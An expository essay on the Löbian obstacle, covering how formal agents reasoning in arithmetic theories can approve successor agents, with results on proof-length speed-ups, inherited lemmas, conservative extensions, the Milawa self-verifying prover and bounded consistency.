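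*A simple model of the Loebstacle* gives a numerical example of this kind of failure, in which all the agents use PA. At step n, an agent can continue, quit or explode. Quitting is worth 0 and exploding is worth −10. Continuing earns 1/2ⁿ and lets the next agent choose, so continuing forever from step 0 earns 2 in total. Each agent goes through pairs of an action and a value, from the highest value down, and takes the first action that PA proves is worth at least the paired value.

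Suppose the next agent's first pair is exploding with a value above −10. The claim is false, so the agent finds no proof and does not explode. But if PA were inconsistent, the agent would find a proof and explode, and PA cannot rule this out because it cannot prove its own consistency. The present agent therefore cannot prove that continuing is worth more than −9. It can prove that quitting is worth 0, so it quits, and the line loses up to 2 even though the next agent would not have exploded.

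The result depends on the order of the searches. If PA proves that every agent first considers continuing, with a value low enough to be true, Löb's theorem implies that they all continue. The order matters less on the consistency chain, because an agent at generation n proves Con(Tₙ₊₁) and can therefore rule out its successor proving the false claim about exploding.

Inaction is safe only if the agent may do nothing without first proving that doing nothing is safe. According to *Vingean Reflection*, most logical agents with a strict safety requirement would choose to destroy themselves, because they cannot prove that they will be safe in the future. Agents on a descending chain avoid this by building successors they can approve.

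### Evidence from mathematics and software

The large speed-ups that logicians have proved mostly concern consistency statements and fast-growing functions. The results for ordinary theorems are more mixed. *Ramsey's theorem for pairs, collection, and proof size* (Kołodziejczyk, Wong and Yokoyama, 2020) describes two patterns among well-known pairs of theories in which the stronger one proves no new theorems of some class. The stronger theory shortens proofs either by a tower of exponentials or by at most a polynomial. Extending PA with sets of numbers defined by arithmetical formulas, for instance, gives the tower. Similarly, *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* reports that allowing induction for Σ1 statements gives a more than exponential speed-up over primitive recursive arithmetic, but that then adding some apparatus for sets shortens proofs very little.

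Ramsey's theorem for pairs, a test case from ordinary mathematics, states that if every pair of whole numbers is coloured red or blue, some infinite set of numbers has all its pairs in one colour. Kołodziejczyk and colleagues add this theorem as an axiom to RCA₀, a standard base theory for computable mathematics that has induction for Σ1 statements. For a broad class of simple sentences, proofs that use the new axiom translate back into RCA₀ with only polynomial growth. Over a weaker base without that induction, removing the axiom can lengthen proofs by a tower of exponentials, even for Σ1 sentences. The effect also appears with bounded consistency statements.

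In *The cohesive and stable Ramsey theorems and proof size*, Kołodziejczyk and Sun (2026) split the theorem into two parts over this weaker base. The cohesive part provides, for every colouring, an infinite set on which each number's colour with later numbers eventually stops changing. It gives a tower-sized speed-up for Π1 sentences. The stable part provides an infinite one-coloured set for any colouring that already behaves this way, and it gives at most a polynomial speed-up for the class they study.

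They explain such differences by how large a finite set must be to guarantee a one-coloured subset of a given size. For arbitrary colourings, the required size grows roughly exponentially. This lets the new axiom extend the range of numbers over which the weak theory can do induction, which shortens proofs. For colourings that come from partial orders, the required size grows only polynomially and there is no large speed-up. There might also be a third pattern, as *Π⁰₄ conservation of Ramsey's theorem for pairs* (2024) leaves open whether the theorem gives an exponential speed-up over RCA₀ with a further principle added.

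These results are encouraging for the consistency chain, though they are not about it. The tower-sized growth in proof length over the weaker base comes from missing induction, and every theory on the chain has all the induction of PA, so that result does not carry over. The polynomial results do not carry over either, because each parent on the chain proves Π1 theorems that its successor lacks.

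Researchers have measured proof sizes in program verification, but only within a single logic. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) found a consistent quadratic relation between the size of a formal statement and the size of its proof in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*. The sample was 15,018 lemmas from the verification of the operating-system kernel seL4 and a public archive of formal proofs, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*. If the relation holds for an agent's tasks, a statement ten times as large needs a proof about a hundred times as large.

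The quadratic relation also makes the ratio of proof to code misleading, because a larger system has a higher ratio even if its proof method is just as good. microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) criticises a published table that lists 20 lines of proof per line of code for seL4 and 5 for a system called Ironclad.

Quadratic growth is mild compared with the speed-ups above, which suggests that ordinary verification proofs do not grow explosively. But the sample contains only finished proofs, measured as written, so it leaves out any lemma whose proof was too long to complete. The seL4 proofs also use higher-order logic, which is stronger than PA and proves Con(PA), so the figures don't show how long the same lemmas would take to prove in the next weaker theory. To find out, one could count how many of the existing proofs use more than PA and try to rewrite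 those in PA.

The machine that runs certified programs is an exception, because the known bounds apply to it. Suppose it refuses proofs longer than N symbols and stops every program after a fixed number of steps. Its safety sentence is then Δ0 and provable in PA. The sentence still implies that T₁₀ is consistent for proofs up to a length slightly below N, so the lower bound for bounded consistency applies to generation 10, while generation 9 has a short proof. With the illustrative constants used earlier, the bound shows a difference between generations 9 and 10 only if N is more than about five million.

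## Handing down proven statements and faster rules

Generation 9 can spare generation 10 the long safety proof by adding the safety sentence to generation 10's axioms as a lemma, meaning a sentence that a parent has proved and passes on. The successor can then prove the safety sentence in one line by citing the axiom. But the successor's theory is now Tₙ₊₁ plus a lemma, and the parent has to approve that theory.

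### Lemmas on the consistency chain

A parent on the consistency chain trusts its successor's Π1 theorems because it can prove that the successor's theory is consistent. It may therefore add a lemma λ whenever it can prove Con(Tₙ₊₁ + λ). If λ is a Δ0 statement, it always can:

1. The parent proves λ in Tₙ.
2. PA proves "if λ, then PA proves λ", because a PA proof can write out the steps of a successful bounded check.
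3. So Tₙ proves that PA proves λ, and therefore that Tₙ₊₁ proves λ.
4. A sentence that Tₙ₊₁ already proves gives it no new theorems. If Tₙ₊₁ + λ led to a contradiction, Tₙ₊₁ would too.
5. Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), so it proves Con(Tₙ₊₁ + λ).

Line 3 states that a proof exists but does not give the proof. Let λ be Con_T(10¹⁰⁰), where T is Tₙ₊₁. With the illustrative constants used earlier, the parent proves λ in 13,300 symbols, while the successor would need at least 10²⁵ on its own. Line 2 adds little to the parent's proof, since one PA proof covers every N and the parent only substitutes 10¹⁰⁰. If the parent hands down λ as a lemma, the successor's proof of λ is only as long as λ itself, a fixed formula containing 10¹⁰⁰ written in 333 binary digits.

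Line 2 also holds for Σ1 statements, because one successful check proves them. For example, the parent can hand down the statement "this program halts" even if no one could run the program long enough to see it halt.

Agents also pass lemmas to their successors. The successor cites λ and repeats lines 2 to 5 for Tₙ₊₂ + λ, and the proof stays about the same length in each generation. So if the machine that runs programs certified in T₁₀ limits proof length and running time, one extra axiom gives every later generation a short proof that it is safe.

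A statement about all inputs, such as "this program sorts every list within n² steps", is Π1, and line 2 fails for it. If the parent's proof uses only PA, the parent can still reach line 3 by confirming the proof inside its own theory. Pudlák assumes only a weak arithmetic for this step, and the confirmation's length is polynomial in the length of the proof.

### Why the parent cannot hand down Con(Tₙ₊₁)

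The parent also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), which would be the most useful lemma to hand down. But if Tₙ is consistent, it can't prove that Tₙ₊₁ + Con(Tₙ₊₁) is consistent. This stronger theory proves the parent's added axiom, "if ψ(n), then Con(Tₙ₊₁)", so it proves everything that Tₙ proves, and PA can verify this. If Tₙ proved the stronger theory consistent, it would therefore prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. The same argument rules out handing down the safety sentence of the machine without limits, which is equivalent to Con(T₁₀).

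The successor can come very close, however. Let M be an exponential tower of 100 twos. The parent's proof of "M exists, and no proof in T of at most M symbols ends in a contradiction" is almost as short as its proof of Con_T(10¹⁰⁰). This is a Σ1 statement, so the parent can hand it down. It implies Con_T(N) for every smaller N, so the lemma covers every proof that a physical machine could write out.

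T proves Con_T(M) whether or not T is consistent, and Pudlák shows that T has a short proof of this fact. A designer might therefore try to do without the lemma by adding a rule that lets the successor accept any Δ0 statement it has proved to be provable in T.

The parent cannot approve this rule. If T proved its own inconsistency, the successor would have a proof that T proves 0 = 1, and the rule would let it accept 0 = 1. To rule this out, the parent would have to prove that T does not prove its own inconsistency, which again amounts to proving the consistency of T + Con(T). The parent can, however, add Con_T(1), Con_T(2), Con_T(3) and so on as an infinite list of axioms, because PA proves in one general argument that T proves each of them.

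### Lemmas on the other designs

On the soundness chain, a parent can hand down any sentence φ that it has proved, whatever its form.

1. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ + φ proves χ(x). Then Tₙ₊₁ proves "if φ, then χ(x)".
2. By the soundness schema of Tₙ₊₁, this conditional is true.
3. Tₙ proves φ, so χ(x) follows.

The argument covers even Con(Tₙ₊₁), which each later agent can pass on. It needs only the soundness schema, so it also works on the finite ladder. In both designs, a parent can therefore preserve any particular theorem it thinks worth keeping. A parent still cannot hand down the whole soundness schema of Tₙ₊₁, which consists of infinitely many sentences, because the successor would then have the parent's full theory. On the soundness chain, a parent may also hand down false theorems, such as "some later agent presses the button", so lemmas do not prevent procrastination.

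With Fallenstein's κ, lemmas make up for the loss that affects goals tied to a fixed date. In the example of the valve at step 100, the agent at step 50 may assume κ > 50, which is enough to prove Con(PA+50), and it can add Con(PA+50) to the axioms of the agent at step 51. If the successor proves φ using this lemma, then Tκ proves "if Con(PA+50), then φ". The schema lowers κ in φ and leaves the lemma unchanged, because the lemma does not mention κ. The parent then supplies its own proof of Con(PA+50).

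### What the parent has to foresee

The parent has to choose the lemmas when it builds the successor. If the parent kept running and later reported that it had proved some Δ0 statement, the successor could not act on the report, because it would first have to prove that Tₙ proves no false Δ0 statements. This claim is equivalent to Con(Tₙ), which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove.

The parent needs little foresight for bounded consistency, because one enormous M covers every smaller case. For other tasks, it is harder to anticipate which lemmas will be useful. A parent that knew all of them in advance would already have done most of the successor's work, which the Vingean principle rules out.

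The speed-up theorem still applies when the parent hands down a finite list of lemmas λ. Tₙ₊₁ + λ has the same theorems as Tₙ₊₁, so it doesn't prove Con(Tₙ₊₁) either, and there is no computable limit on how much longer its proofs can be than the parent's.

Some of the sentences that show this are still easy to hand down. For a fast-growing f, the sentence "Con(T) or β" has a short proof for the parent but only a very long one for the successor, where β is the statement that T has no proof of the disjunction within f(k) symbols. When PA proves that f always returns a value, the parent can prove β itself in a few lines, because the argument that β is true needs only the consistency of T. β is a Σ1 statement, so the parent can hand it down, and the successor can then derive the disjunction immediately.

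### Adding sets to the successor's theory

A designer who cannot predict the successor's tasks can instead give it better means of proof. The standard example is ACA₀, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers. For each formula without set quantifiers, it adds to PA an axiom that the numbers satisfying the formula form a set. Its induction principle is a single axiom about sets. ACA₀ is a conservative extension of PA, so it proves no new theorems that mention only numbers.

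*Unprovability in Mathematics* (2021) uses models to prove that every sentence about numbers provable in ACA₀ is also provable in PA. The proof starts with any structure that satisfies PA and adds as sets exactly the collections that formulas define in it. The result satisfies ACA₀, because induction for a definable set is an axiom of PA. If PA does not prove a sentence about numbers, the sentence is false in some structure that satisfies PA. It stays false after the sets are added, so ACA₀ does not prove it either. *Classical Predicative Logic-Enriched Type Theories* (2009) gives a more elementary proof by interpreting a statement about all sets as a statement about all formulas of PA.

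Let A be the successor's own added axiom, "if ψ(n+1), then Con(Tₙ₊₂)". The parent wants the successor to reason in ACA₀ + A instead of PA + A.

1. Suppose ACA₀ + A proves 0 = 1. Then ACA₀ proves "not A".
2. "Not A" mentions no sets, so by conservation PA proves it.
3. Tₙ₊₁ is PA + A, so it is inconsistent.
4. Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), so it proves Con(ACA₀ + A).

The parent can therefore trust the successor's Π1 theorems as before. Line 2 requires the conservation result to be provable in the parent's theory, not just true.

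PA cannot talk about arbitrary structures, but it can prove as much of this as line 2 needs. If Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, PA can define one particular structure that satisfies it and add the definable sets. Finitely many axioms suffice for ACA₀, and by Gentzen's cut elimination theorem, any contradiction derived from them also has a proof whose formulas are no more complicated than the axioms. PA can define truth in this structure for formulas of limited complexity, so it can show that every line of such a proof would be true there. But 0 = 1 is false there, so no such proof exists.

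Every generation can therefore use the same PA proof, and the successor can use it to give ACA₀ to its own successor. On the soundness chain, a similar argument lets the parent trust everything the extension proves about numbers alone.

### How much shorter the proofs become

Pakhomov and Daoud (2026), in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, credit Pudlák with showing that ACA₀ can shorten PA's proofs by a stack of exponentials. Solovay (2002), in *ACA, Conservativeness, Speed-up, etc*, gives bounds for one family of sentences, from work he describes as unpublished. The nth sentence is the claim that PA with induction only for Σ_N formulas is consistent, where N is a stack of n twos. Its shortest proof in ACA₀ is between cn² and Cn² long, for constants c and C that he says are not extreme.

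In PA, the proof needs at least about N symbols. A shorter proof could only use induction for formulas with fewer than N alternating quantifiers, so the restricted theory would prove its own consistency, contradicting Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. At n = 5, the proof length is 25 times a constant in ACA₀ and more than 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ symbols in PA.

These sentences do not matter on the consistency chain, because every generation there proves Con(PA) and so has short proofs of them. The relevant sentences are the successor's own bounded consistency statements, and the following construction gives them short proofs in ACA₀ + A. A number x is reached if some set correctly records which arithmetical formulas of depth up to x are true.

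1. If x is reached, so is x + 1, because a formula can define the new record from the old one.
2. If x is reached, no proof in T of at most x symbols ends in a contradiction, since every line of such a proof is true according to the record.
3. ACA₀ cannot conclude by induction that every x is reached, because "some set records" quantifies over sets. It has to climb to each particular number.
4. Let J(x) say that for every reached y, y + 2ˣ is also reached. J(0) holds by line 1. J(x) implies J(x+1), because adding 2ˣ twice adds 2ˣ⁺¹.
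5. So J(x) gives a proof that 2ˣ is reached. Repeating the construction on J itself gives 2 to the power 2ˣ, and n rounds reach a stack of n twos.

J contains "reached" twice, so a direct definition would double in length every round. Using an equivalent formula that contains "reached" only once keeps the rounds short, as it did for Gentzen's.

Pudlák gives an argument of this kind for Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB), which extends ZF with classes much as ACA₀ extends PA with sets. If N is an exponential tower of n twos, GB has proofs of length proportional to n² that no ZF proof of a contradiction has N or fewer symbols. Proofs of the same statement in ZF have length at least a fixed power of N.

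Because 10¹⁰⁰ is less than an exponential tower of five twos, the successor can prove Con_T(10¹⁰⁰) in ACA₀ + A with a few rounds of the construction. The parent does not have to know the number in advance.

This does not recover everything that the parent can do. Solovay also proved an upper limit for the set-theoretic case, again a stack of exponentials, with height proportional to the square root of the proof's length. Cut elimination gives a computable limit for ACA₀ + A too. If some computable function bounded the proof lengths of ACA₀ + A in terms of the parent's, combining the two limits would give a computable bound for Tₙ₊₁, which the speed-up theorem rules out.

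### Choosing an extension the parent can approve

The results on Ramsey's theorem showed that a conservative extension does not always shorten proofs, but different axioms can make a large difference without adding vocabulary. Pakhomov and Daoud compare two ways to axiomatize Presburger arithmetic, the theory of addition. One uses induction, and the other has a separate axiom for each prime p, which states that every number leaves one of the remainders 0 to p − 1 when divided by p. Both prove exactly the true sentences. One example for each n is the sentence "every x can be divided with remainder by every y up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ".

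With induction on x, the proof is polynomial in n. Without it, the proof must use the axiom for some prime above half that limit, and this axiom alone has more than 2^(2ⁿ − 1) symbols. The statement that needs these long proofs is an ordinary one about division and doesn't mention proofs or consistency.

The parent must prove that an extension is conservative, which rules out some attractive extensions. In *Lévy–Montague reflection is Π¹₁-conservative over WKL₀*, Pakhomov (2026) adds a powerful principle to WKL₀, a theory of numbers and sets with less induction than PA. Under this principle, every set belongs to a countable collection of sets in which a given formula has the same truth value as in the full universe of sets. The principle adds no new theorems about numbers, but the proof of this builds a tower of uncountably many extensions. Pakhomov can formalize the proof only by assuming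 that full second-order arithmetic is 1-consistent, and leaves open whether weaker assumptions would suffice.

A parent on the consistency chain cannot prove that assumption. The assumption implies that F_ε₀ always returns a value, and PA cannot prove this even with the chain's Π1 axioms added. So a parent with only such axioms could not approve the extension by this route, even in a chain built over a weaker base than PA.

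### Milawa, a prover that replaces its own checker

Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe a working system that speeds up its own rules of proof. Milawa's kernel, the part that must be correct, is 1,700 lines of Lisp. Its original checker, Level 1, accepts only proofs that spell out every primitive step. A command called "switch" replaces the current checker with a new program, but only after the current checker has accepted a proof of this fidelity claim:

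> Whenever the new checker accepts a proof of φ, there is a Level 1 proof of φ.

The claim is only that the new checker is conservative, not that Level 1 proves only true statements. Löb's theorem is therefore no obstacle, and Milawa can keep one logic throughout. The kernel stores every theorem it has accepted and lets later proofs cite it in one step, so new checkers inherit lemmas too.

Davis first hoped to verify all of Milawa's proof methods with Level 1 proofs, but these became overwhelmingly large. His dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover*, explains that he instead introduced a series of checkers up to Level 11 and translated the fidelity proof for each level into a proof that the level below could check. Each new level had to shorten later proofs substantially but stay simple enough for the current checker to verify.

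Level 2 adds 26 derived rules of propositional logic, one of which replaces eight primitive steps. Its fidelity proof contains 4,188 theorems and occupies 1.7 GB. The proofs for the whole series contain 13,563 theorems and total 8.4 GB. The verified version of the system takes five days to check them all.

At each level, Davis and Myreen built the same proof about Milawa's routine for evaluating expressions. They measured its size in conses, the pairs used to build Lisp data.

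| Level | What it adds | Size (million conses) | Time to build (seconds) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primitive steps only | Failed after allocating over 25 GB | – | – |
| 2 | Propositional rules | 8,289 | 6,238 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 2,879 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for handling goals | 1,117 | 2,279 | 2,816 |
| 7 | Full splitting of goals into cases | 222 | 768 | 1,874 |
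| 9 | Unconditional rewriting | 129 | 167 | 440 |
| 10 | Conditional rewriting | 58 | 65 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining methods | 27 | 8 | 163 |

From Level 2 to Level 11, the proof shrinks by a factor of about 300, and checking time falls from nearly nine hours to under three minutes. The Level 10 proof is less than half the size of the Level 9 proof but takes slightly longer to check, because each step takes more work. The gains also depend on the theorem, since a proof that hardly uses case splitting benefits little from Level 7.

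To prove that Level 1 itself is sound, Davis and Myreen used HOL4, whose logic is stronger than Milawa's. They proved that Milawa never accepts a false statement, no matter how anyone uses the switch command, and extended the proof down to the machine code. HOL4 therefore has roughly the role of a parent agent, with Milawa as its successor.

A designer who wants successors on the consistency chain to install new checkers themselves has to change the fidelity claim, because "For every accepted proof, there is a Level 1 proof" is Π2 and the parent trusts its successor only for Π1 statements. The designer can add to the claim a bound on the length of the Level 1 proof, given by a computable function that PA proves total, such as a stack of exponentials. The claim is then Π1, so the parent can trust the successor's proof of it.

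### Reflection in HOL

Fallenstein and Kumar's tool in HOL4 is built to support trust in later versions, not to shorten proofs. It uses the ordinary "outer" HOL and an "inner" copy defined inside it. For a given sentence, it produces a theorem that if inner HOL proves the sentence, the sentence is true. It starts from a general proof that inner HOL is sound, then works through the sentence part by part to show that each part means the same in both copies.

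The extra logical strength required is the assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Fallenstein and Kumar report about 1,800 lines of program code and 1,000 lines of proof script, but no running times or proof lengths. The user has to list the definitions on which the sentence depends. The tool does not support lists that contain new axioms, so a designer could not use it unchanged for a successor whose lemmas are axioms.

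Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that their approach could also support an extensible prover like Milawa. Such a prover would accept any new checker that provably accepts only true statements, even if the old checker could not prove some of those statements. They leave the comparison with Milawa's requirement to future work.

John Harrison's 1995 survey of computational reflection, which replaces proof steps with a verified program, found no evidence that reflection had ever made an infeasible proof feasible, although it sometimes saved a lot of time. Milawa's later results suggest that reflection can do this, since one example proof exhausted 25 GB at Level 1 and took eight seconds to build at Level 11. But Milawa's Level 1 is unusually primitive, and Davis and Myreen note that proofs in higher-order logic are likely to be much shorter from the start.

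## Giving the successor a stronger theory and a limit on proof length

ACA₀ and faster checkers shorten the successor's proofs, but the successor still lacks some theorems that the parent can prove. It would have all of them if it reasoned in the parent's own theory T, or in a theory S that contains T, but no consistent parent can approve such a successor in the usual way. Every proof in T is also a proof in S, so a contradiction in T would be a contradiction in S. So if T proved Con(S), it would also prove Con(T), and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem T would be inconsistent.

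If S is consistent, T can still prove Con_S(N) for each particular N, because Con_S(N) concerns only finitely many proofs. So a parent can approve a successor that reasons in S, provided the successor's checker rejects every proof longer than N symbols.

### Trust up to a fixed length

Suppose the tank and its surroundings are computable, and let φ(b) be "if the agent does b, the tank stays sealed for a year". The parent reasons in T:

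1. Suppose the successor accepts a proof of φ(b) in S with at most N symbols, but φ(b) is false.
2. Then a simulation of the tank shows a leak within the year. S can reproduce the simulation as a proof that φ(b) is false. Let M be the largest number of symbols that such a proof needs.
3. The two proofs together form a contradiction in S of about N + M symbols.
4. Con_S(N + M) rules this out, so φ(b) is true.

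Line 2 adds little to the parent's proof, because the parent proves Con_S(N + M) only once, and that proof covers every action and every proof of up to N symbols. Let N and M both be a billion, and suppose an action takes 100 bits to describe. Simulating the tank for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ actions would take about 10³⁹ symbols. If the proof of Con_S(N + M) grows with the square of N + M, it takes 4 × 10¹⁸ symbols.

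The limit M matters most for goals with no end date. If the successor proves "this file is never overwritten", the parent can rule out only violations that can be checked within M symbols. With Con(S), the parent could rule out any violation, no matter how long the check is.

Claims that something exists are harder to trust. Suppose the successor proves "some 1,000-bit valve setting keeps the tank sealed", and this is false. A refutation may have to go through all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings, so M is enormous. For such claims the parent needs a stronger statement, that if S proves in at most N symbols that a witness of limited length exists, then one does exist. Pudlák studies this as a finite reflection principle. A designer can usually avoid the problem by requiring the successor to write down a specific setting, since a single simulation can refute a claim about one setting.

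### What the approval costs

On the consistency chain, the parent proves Con(Tₙ₊₁) and then substitutes the digits of any particular N, so its proof grows only as log N. If the successor instead uses a theory S that contains T, the parent's proof of Con_S(N) must grow at least as a power of N. This is because Con_S(N) immediately gives Con_T(N), and by Friedman's lower bound, T's proofs of Con_T(N) need at least N^ε symbols. Pudlák points out that the lower bound also proves Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If T proved Con(T), substitution would give proofs of logarithmic length for every Con_T(N), which the bound rules out.

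The lower bound concerns consistency statements only. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem that applies to any claim. Write □ₖp for "some proof of p in T has at most k symbols", and let E(n) be the number of symbols that T needs to confirm that a given proof of n symbols exists. Critch expects E(n) to be proportional to n in provers built for easy checking, and in that case the theorem reads:

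> Let f be a computable function that grows faster than the logarithm. If T proves "for every k, if □_f(k) p(k), then p(k)", then T proves p(k) for every k beyond some point.

Let k be the code of an action and p(k) the claim that this action leads to G or ∅. A designer might let the successor use the parent's theory with a limit on proof length that depends on the action, for example d² symbols for an action whose code has d digits. This limit grows faster than log k. If the parent could justify it in one general proof, the parent could also prove p(k) for every large enough k, which is the Löbian obstacle again.

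The theorem does not apply to a cap N that is the same for all actions, since a constant does not grow faster than the logarithm. But tracking proof lengths through Critch's proof for a single claim p shows that the approval must still be long. Suppose T proves "if □_N p, then p" in n symbols.

1. Self-reference gives a sentence L equivalent to "if □_g L, then p", where g is slightly larger than n.
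2. Suppose L has a proof of g symbols. T can confirm that proof in E(g) symbols. Combining the proof, the confirmation and the definition of L gives a proof of p with little more than g + E(g) symbols.
3. If N is at least that large, the parent's trust in proofs of up to N symbols yields p. So T proves "if □_g L, then p", which is L, and the proof fits into g symbols.
4. T confirms this proof in E(g) symbols and concludes p.

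If E(n) is 10n and the approval is n symbols long, a cap of more than about 11n would let the parent prove p itself in about 11n symbols. A sound parent cannot prove p when p is false, so a parent whose successor could consider even one harmful action must use at least about N/11 symbols to approve a cap of N.

The theorem can sometimes help the designer. Critch's example is a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The program cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of it cooperate once k is large enough, though they seem bound to wait for each other and then defect. The dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists Critch asked all got this wrong at first. The source code guarantees that a short proof of cooperation leads to cooperation, so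 the theorem applies and implies that both cooperate. This does not carry over to a claim about a leaking tank, because no program makes that claim true by finding a proof of it.

### One payment for all later generations

If every agent has a cap on proof length, its proof approving a successor must fit within its own cap. Suppose that all agents use T, that approving a successor with a cap of N takes N² symbols, and that M is negligible. An agent with a cap of 10¹² can then approve a successor with a cap of a million. That successor can approve one with a cap of a thousand, which can approve one with a cap of about 32. If approval takes 10N symbols instead, the cap takes nine generations to fall from 10¹² to a thousand.

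Lemmas stop the decline on the consistency chain. Let λ be the sentence Con_T₀(H), where T₀ is the first agent's theory and H = N + M.

1. The first agent proves λ in T₀, at a price polynomial in H.
2. λ is a Δ0 statement, so the first agent can hand it down as a lemma. Its successor reasons in T₁ + λ with no limit on length, and may also act on proofs in T₀ of at most N symbols.
3. The first agent trusts the unlimited part because it can prove Con(T₁ + λ), and the limited part because of λ.
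4. The successor gives the next agent T₂ + λ and the same permission. It already has λ as an axiom, so it doesn't have to pay for the proof again.

Every later generation can then use the first agent's theory for any proof of up to N symbols. The first agent does not have to foresee which theorems its descendants will want, which is the main difficulty with handing down individual lemmas. For example, generation 50 cannot prove in its own theory that the machine that runs programs certified in T₁₀ is safe. But T₀ proves it, and generation 50 may act on that proof, with the assurance that no violation that can be checked in up to M symbols will occur.

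The proof length needed for λ is uncertain, because the known lower and upper bounds are far apart. Only the first agent has known proofs of polynomial length, because no polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of T₀ are known in T₁.

### Stronger theories that a parent can certify

The parent could offer the successor a theory stronger than the parent's own. The added proof length is acceptable if T simulates S, meaning that T proves Con_S(N) with proofs whose length is polynomial in N. T simulates itself, by the truth definitions described earlier, and it also simulates several known kinds of stronger theory.

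Monroe (2026), in *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, restates Emil Jeřábek's argument for the case where T can interpret S. This means that the sentences of S can be translated so that T proves the translation of every axiom of S. The translation turns a proof of a contradiction in S into a proof of a contradiction in T that is only polynomially longer. So Con_S(N) follows from Con_T(p(N)) for some polynomial p, and T has short proofs of Con_T(p(N)).

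Monroe's own theorem needs no interpretation. It uses S¹₂, Samuel Buss's weak arithmetic, which can prove that a function of a certain simple form always returns a value only if some program computes the function in polynomial time. Suppose S¹₂ proves "if T is consistent, then T + φ is consistent". Then T simulates T + φ:

1. The assumption says that for every contradiction in T + φ there is a contradiction in T.
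2. By a theorem of Rohit Parikh, S¹₂ can prove such a statement only if the second contradiction is at most polynomially longer than the first. Let q be the polynomial.
3. S¹₂ therefore proves, for all n at once, that Con_T(q(n)) implies Con_{T+φ}(n).
4. T substitutes N and adds its own short proof of Con_T(q(N)).

For example, let φ be "T is inconsistent". A consistent T does not prove Con(T), so adding φ to T causes no contradiction. S¹₂ can carry out this reasoning, so a parent that reasons in T can certify, with a short proof, a capped successor whose axioms include the false sentence φ. Bounded trust requires the successor's theory to have no short contradictions, but its axioms can be false.

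Line 2 depends on S¹₂ being weak. Monroe leaves open whether a proof in elementary arithmetic, which has exponentiation, would be enough. The theorem also cannot certify ACA₀ for a parent that reasons in PA. If it could, ACA₀'s very short proofs of Con_PA(N) for towering N would yield equally short proofs in ACA₀ of its own consistency up to a fixed root of N, contrary to the N^ε bound. Parents on the consistency chain don't need the theorem, because they can prove outright that the extension is consistent.

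Pavel Hrubeš found sentences that T simulates although they are as far out of reach as one likes. Let U be any consistent theory that contains T. Hrubeš's sentence φ is equivalent to this:

> For every proof x of φ in U, T has a proof of "not φ" with at most 2^|x| symbols, where |x| is the length of x.

By an argument of Rosser's, φ is true and U does not prove it. Pudlák gives the proof that T nevertheless simulates T + φ:

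1. T checks, one by one, that no string x with 2^|x| < N is a proof of φ in U. There are fewer than N such strings, so this takes polynomially many symbols.
2. Suppose T had a proof of "not φ" with at most N symbols. By line 1, every proof x of φ in U satisfies 2^|x| ≥ N. The proof of "not φ" is then short enough to make φ true.
3. T can write out line 2 as a proof of φ, so it would have a contradiction of polynomial length, say m symbols.
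4. T has a short proof of Con_T(m). So it proves that "not φ" has no proof of up to N symbols, which amounts to Con_{T+φ}(N).

Since U can be far stronger than T, the proof length needed to certify an axiom does not depend on how strong a theory one needs to prove that axiom. Monroe had conjectured that T simulates T + φ only if elementary arithmetic proves that the consistency of T implies that of T + φ, but then used Hrubeš's result to refute this. If U is T + Con(T), a proof of that implication in elementary arithmetic would let U prove Con(T + φ). U would then prove φ, because φ is a Π1 statement, but U does not prove φ. However, φ is useless as an axiom for a working agent because it is only about proofs of itself.

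Freund and Pakhomov give a more natural example, the slow consistency statement that Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann introduced. It uses the fast-growing function F_ε₀:

> Con*(PA): for every x, if F_ε₀(x) has a value, then PA with induction only for Σₓ formulas is consistent.

The slow consistency statement Con*(PA) is equivalent to the ordinary consistency statement for PA with its axioms listed so slowly that induction for Σₙ formulas first appears at step F_ε₀(n). PA cannot prove Con*(PA), and PA + Con*(PA) cannot prove Con(PA). Repeating the slow consistency step ε₀ times reaches Con(PA), so a single step goes only a small part of the way.

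Freund and Pakhomov show that PA simulates PA + Con*(PA). A weak fragment of PA proves in general that if F_ε₀(x) has a value, then PA + Con*(PA) has no contradiction of up to x symbols. PA has a polynomially long proof that F_ε₀(N) has a value, so it can also prove that PA + Con*(PA) has no contradiction of up to N symbols. The same holds for a stronger axiom, slow reflection. With this axiom, the theory can prove that a certain function always returns a value, and that function outgrows every function that PA can prove always returns a value.

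This helps the last agent on the finite ladder, which reasons in PA and has no ladder theory left to give a successor. It can approve a successor with a theory stronger than PA and a limit on proof length. Agents on the consistency chain gain nothing from Con*(PA), because they can all prove Con(PA) already.

### The axiom that each successor loses

On the consistency chain, a successor with theory T loses only Con(T), so that is the sentence a designer would most like to restore. If T simulated T + Con(T), any agent could certify its parent's theory with proofs of polynomial length, without a lemma from the first generation.

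Pudlák conjectured in 1986 that T does not have proofs, of length polynomial in n, that T + Con(T) yields no contradiction within n symbols. Freund and Pakhomov show that their method cannot refute this, because the general statement about F_ε₀ is no longer provable in the weak fragment when Con(PA) replaces Con*(PA). If the conjecture holds, T also lacks such short proofs when Con(T) is replaced by any stronger axiom that implies it. Monroe derives this by replacing each use of Con(T) with its proof from the stronger axiom.

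Simulation is transitive, so if every theory T simulated T + Con(T), every theory would also simulate the result of any finite number of such additions. An agent could then certify the theories of its grandparent and great-grandparent too. Pudlák takes this as a sign that the limit should lie at adding Con(T).

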